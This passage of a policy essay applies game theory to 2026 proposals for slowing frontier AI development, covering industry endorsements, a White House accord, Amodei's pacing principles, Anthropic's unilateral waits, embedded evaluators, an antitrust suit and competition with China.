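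These endorsements were cheap talk, but they may still have had some value. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, exchanging friendly messages helps sincere developers restrain themselves. This works only because some developers would have said something less friendly. If every chief executive would endorse pacing regardless of what he intended to do, rivals learn nothing from an endorsement.

The endorsements were also vague. Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. In a coordination game, this vagueness is a practical problem as well as a political one, because rivals can't tell whether a promise has been broken if they never agreed on what it required.

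### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that asks companies to accept four layers of checks on their work, some by outside evaluators, with independent oversight at board level. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

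Industry leaders sat around one table at the public signing ceremony, so each company knows what the others signed and knows that they know. But their agreement is about internal controls. The terms Basu reports don't limit how fast companies may develop AI, and by his summary, the message to companies is to press ahead and police themselves.

A signatory that broke the accord would face some embarrassment and might lose the president's goodwill. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so companies might also keep their word to avoid stricter rules. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the signatories disagree about whether the accord is a first step towards pacing or a substitute for it, their signatures are weak evidence of who will slow down.

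### The second essay and what Anthropic did

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation covering the leading developers:

- Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
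- Every leading developer would have to host embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would stop developers from immediately using a much more capable model to build the next one. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.
- Models that passed certain capability thresholds would need matching improvements in safety and security before training or deployment could proceed.

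According to Parekh's summary, he also listed steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. After training a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety work can begin at once. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse.

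In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much this would slow AI down, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table gives his median estimates, which he considers highly uncertain. He assumes that both waiting periods apply the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
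|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimated the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, used a simpler calculation: if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would add up to a delay of 84 days. He objected that Anthropic wouldn't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors would too.

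That objection is reasonable if the wait is meant to delay a disaster directly, but even a short wait may be useful as a signal. Lifland thought it worthwhile partly as practice. If evaluators can confirm that Anthropic kept a new model out of capability research for 14 days, developers will know that they could also verify a 90-day wait.

But a signal should put a developer that plans to race at a disadvantage, and it isn't clear that this one does. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think Anthropic had given up much of its lead. Anthropic also calls its steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so it could end them without strictly breaking its word.

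The next table compares the main promises. The entries on breach are judgements, since none of these promises comes with a stated penalty.

| Promise | Who could check it | Cost of a breach | Depends on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic hosts embedded evaluators | Outsiders would probably hear if the evaluators left | Reputation | No |
| Chief executives endorse pacing | Nobody, because it isn't specific | Very little | Yes, for joint limits |
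| White House Accord | Each company's auditors, evaluators and board | Reputation, perhaps stricter laws | No known condition |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Evaluators who can see how staff use the model | Reputation | No, but the longer wait relies on a law |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Evaluators who can see what is training | Reputation | No |
| Anthropic's pause in releases | Anyone | Reputation and customers' trust | No |
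| A leading company would pause if others did | Nobody yet | Very little | Yes |

The pause in releases is the easiest promise to check but probably the least informative about the race, since a developer can keep improving a model it doesn't release. The waiting period and the training delay directly affect the speed of research, but only people inside the company can check them. Embedded evaluators therefore matter more than their small role in the plan suggests, because without them rivals have to take Anthropic's word for both promises.

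Amodei also relies on what he calls the race to the top, which has little to do with trust between rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This changes the payoffs discussed in the earlier sections by making restraint more attractive, since it helps a company hire whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts the strategy, because Anthropic pulls other companies up on safety by staying at the front, which also makes them race on capabilities. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

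### Compulsory delays can backfire

A law could enforce restraint through penalties rather than reputation, but its effect would depend on its details. A 2026 preprint on delayed releases found that compulsory delays after an announcement make firms announce earlier and ship worse systems, while voluntary commitments can keep firms cooperating to delay releases.

If a law required 90 days between announcing a model and releasing it, a developer that expected to finish in 90 days would have a reason to announce immediately, before it knew how good or safe the model would be. Its rivals could respond by announcing their own models. Each developer would then have a launch date to meet, and the law would have produced more capability disclosures, based on less evidence. Under a voluntary arrangement, each developer could instead wait for as long as the others did, which would give it a reason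 not to announce early.

Amodei's speed limit avoids this problem because the wait begins when training ends, but outsiders can't easily see when that happens, and developers keep adjusting models afterwards. The proposal also covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might advance in steps small enough to escape it. In the estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

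He would prefer to cap the computing power that developers devote to AI research, which an inspector could at least measure. Amodei's fifth principle instead requires someone to decide whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its capabilities. Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but he still wants the government to have the power to block models.

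### Do the leaders benefit too much?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but points out that when he proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks all the proposals benefit Anthropic and will be open to revision once they get in its way.

A promise can be believable even when it serves the developer's own interests. Rivals can trust a developer to do what it would want to do anyway, and mutual restraint in a coordination game depends entirely on such self-interest. But a joint slowdown may preserve the leader's advantage. A developer in second place would be agreeing to stay there, so its θ could be higher than the leader's. This objection applies less to unilateral steps, since a leader that waits alone lets its rivals catch up.

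Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors. Anthropic's evaluators would work beside people who earn far more than most nonprofit researchers. If Anthropic's backers matched those salaries, the evaluators would hardly be independent, and if nobody did, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority held by METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator.

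Evaluators can help developers coordinate by reporting truthfully whether a company is keeping its promises, even if they have no authority to stop a training run. A company that expelled them would alarm its rivals. But this works only if rivals trust the evaluators. An evaluator who hoped to be hired by the company might overlook a small breach, and rivals that suspected this would learn little from a favourable report. Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection by asking for a law that would require evaluators at every leading developer. Such a law could also specify who pays the evaluators and whom they report to.

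### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown can look very much like such an agreement. In his first essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about antitrust discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause.

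On 18 September 2026, six days after the first essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

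Developers in a coordination game need to tell each other that they will restrain themselves if others do. Whatever its legal merits, the suit makes this risky, because the more clearly developers say it, the more it resembles an offer. Lawyers would presumably advise them to be vague, which would make these statements less useful. The risk may also favour unilateral steps like Anthropic's and laws that bind every developer equally. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

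### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers, who might take advantage of it. If restraint were worthwhile only when every developer in the world took part, one determined outsider would make it pointless. A lead makes the problem less severe, because the leaders can slow down for a while without being overtaken.

Parekh reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, the wait would use up about 30% to 80% of the lead. It might use less in practice, because Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to learn from if those models came later. Amodei also wants to maintain export controls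 on chips, which would slow Chinese developers directly.

Lifland doesn't think a lead of this size is nearly enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if negotiations failed. The pause would be the kind of leadership Kyriazis and Lou describe, on a much larger scale. But their result requires an irreversible choice, and the United States would have said openly that it might end the pause.

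Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give the two governments a way to tell an accident from an attack and some practice in believing each other, though it wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.
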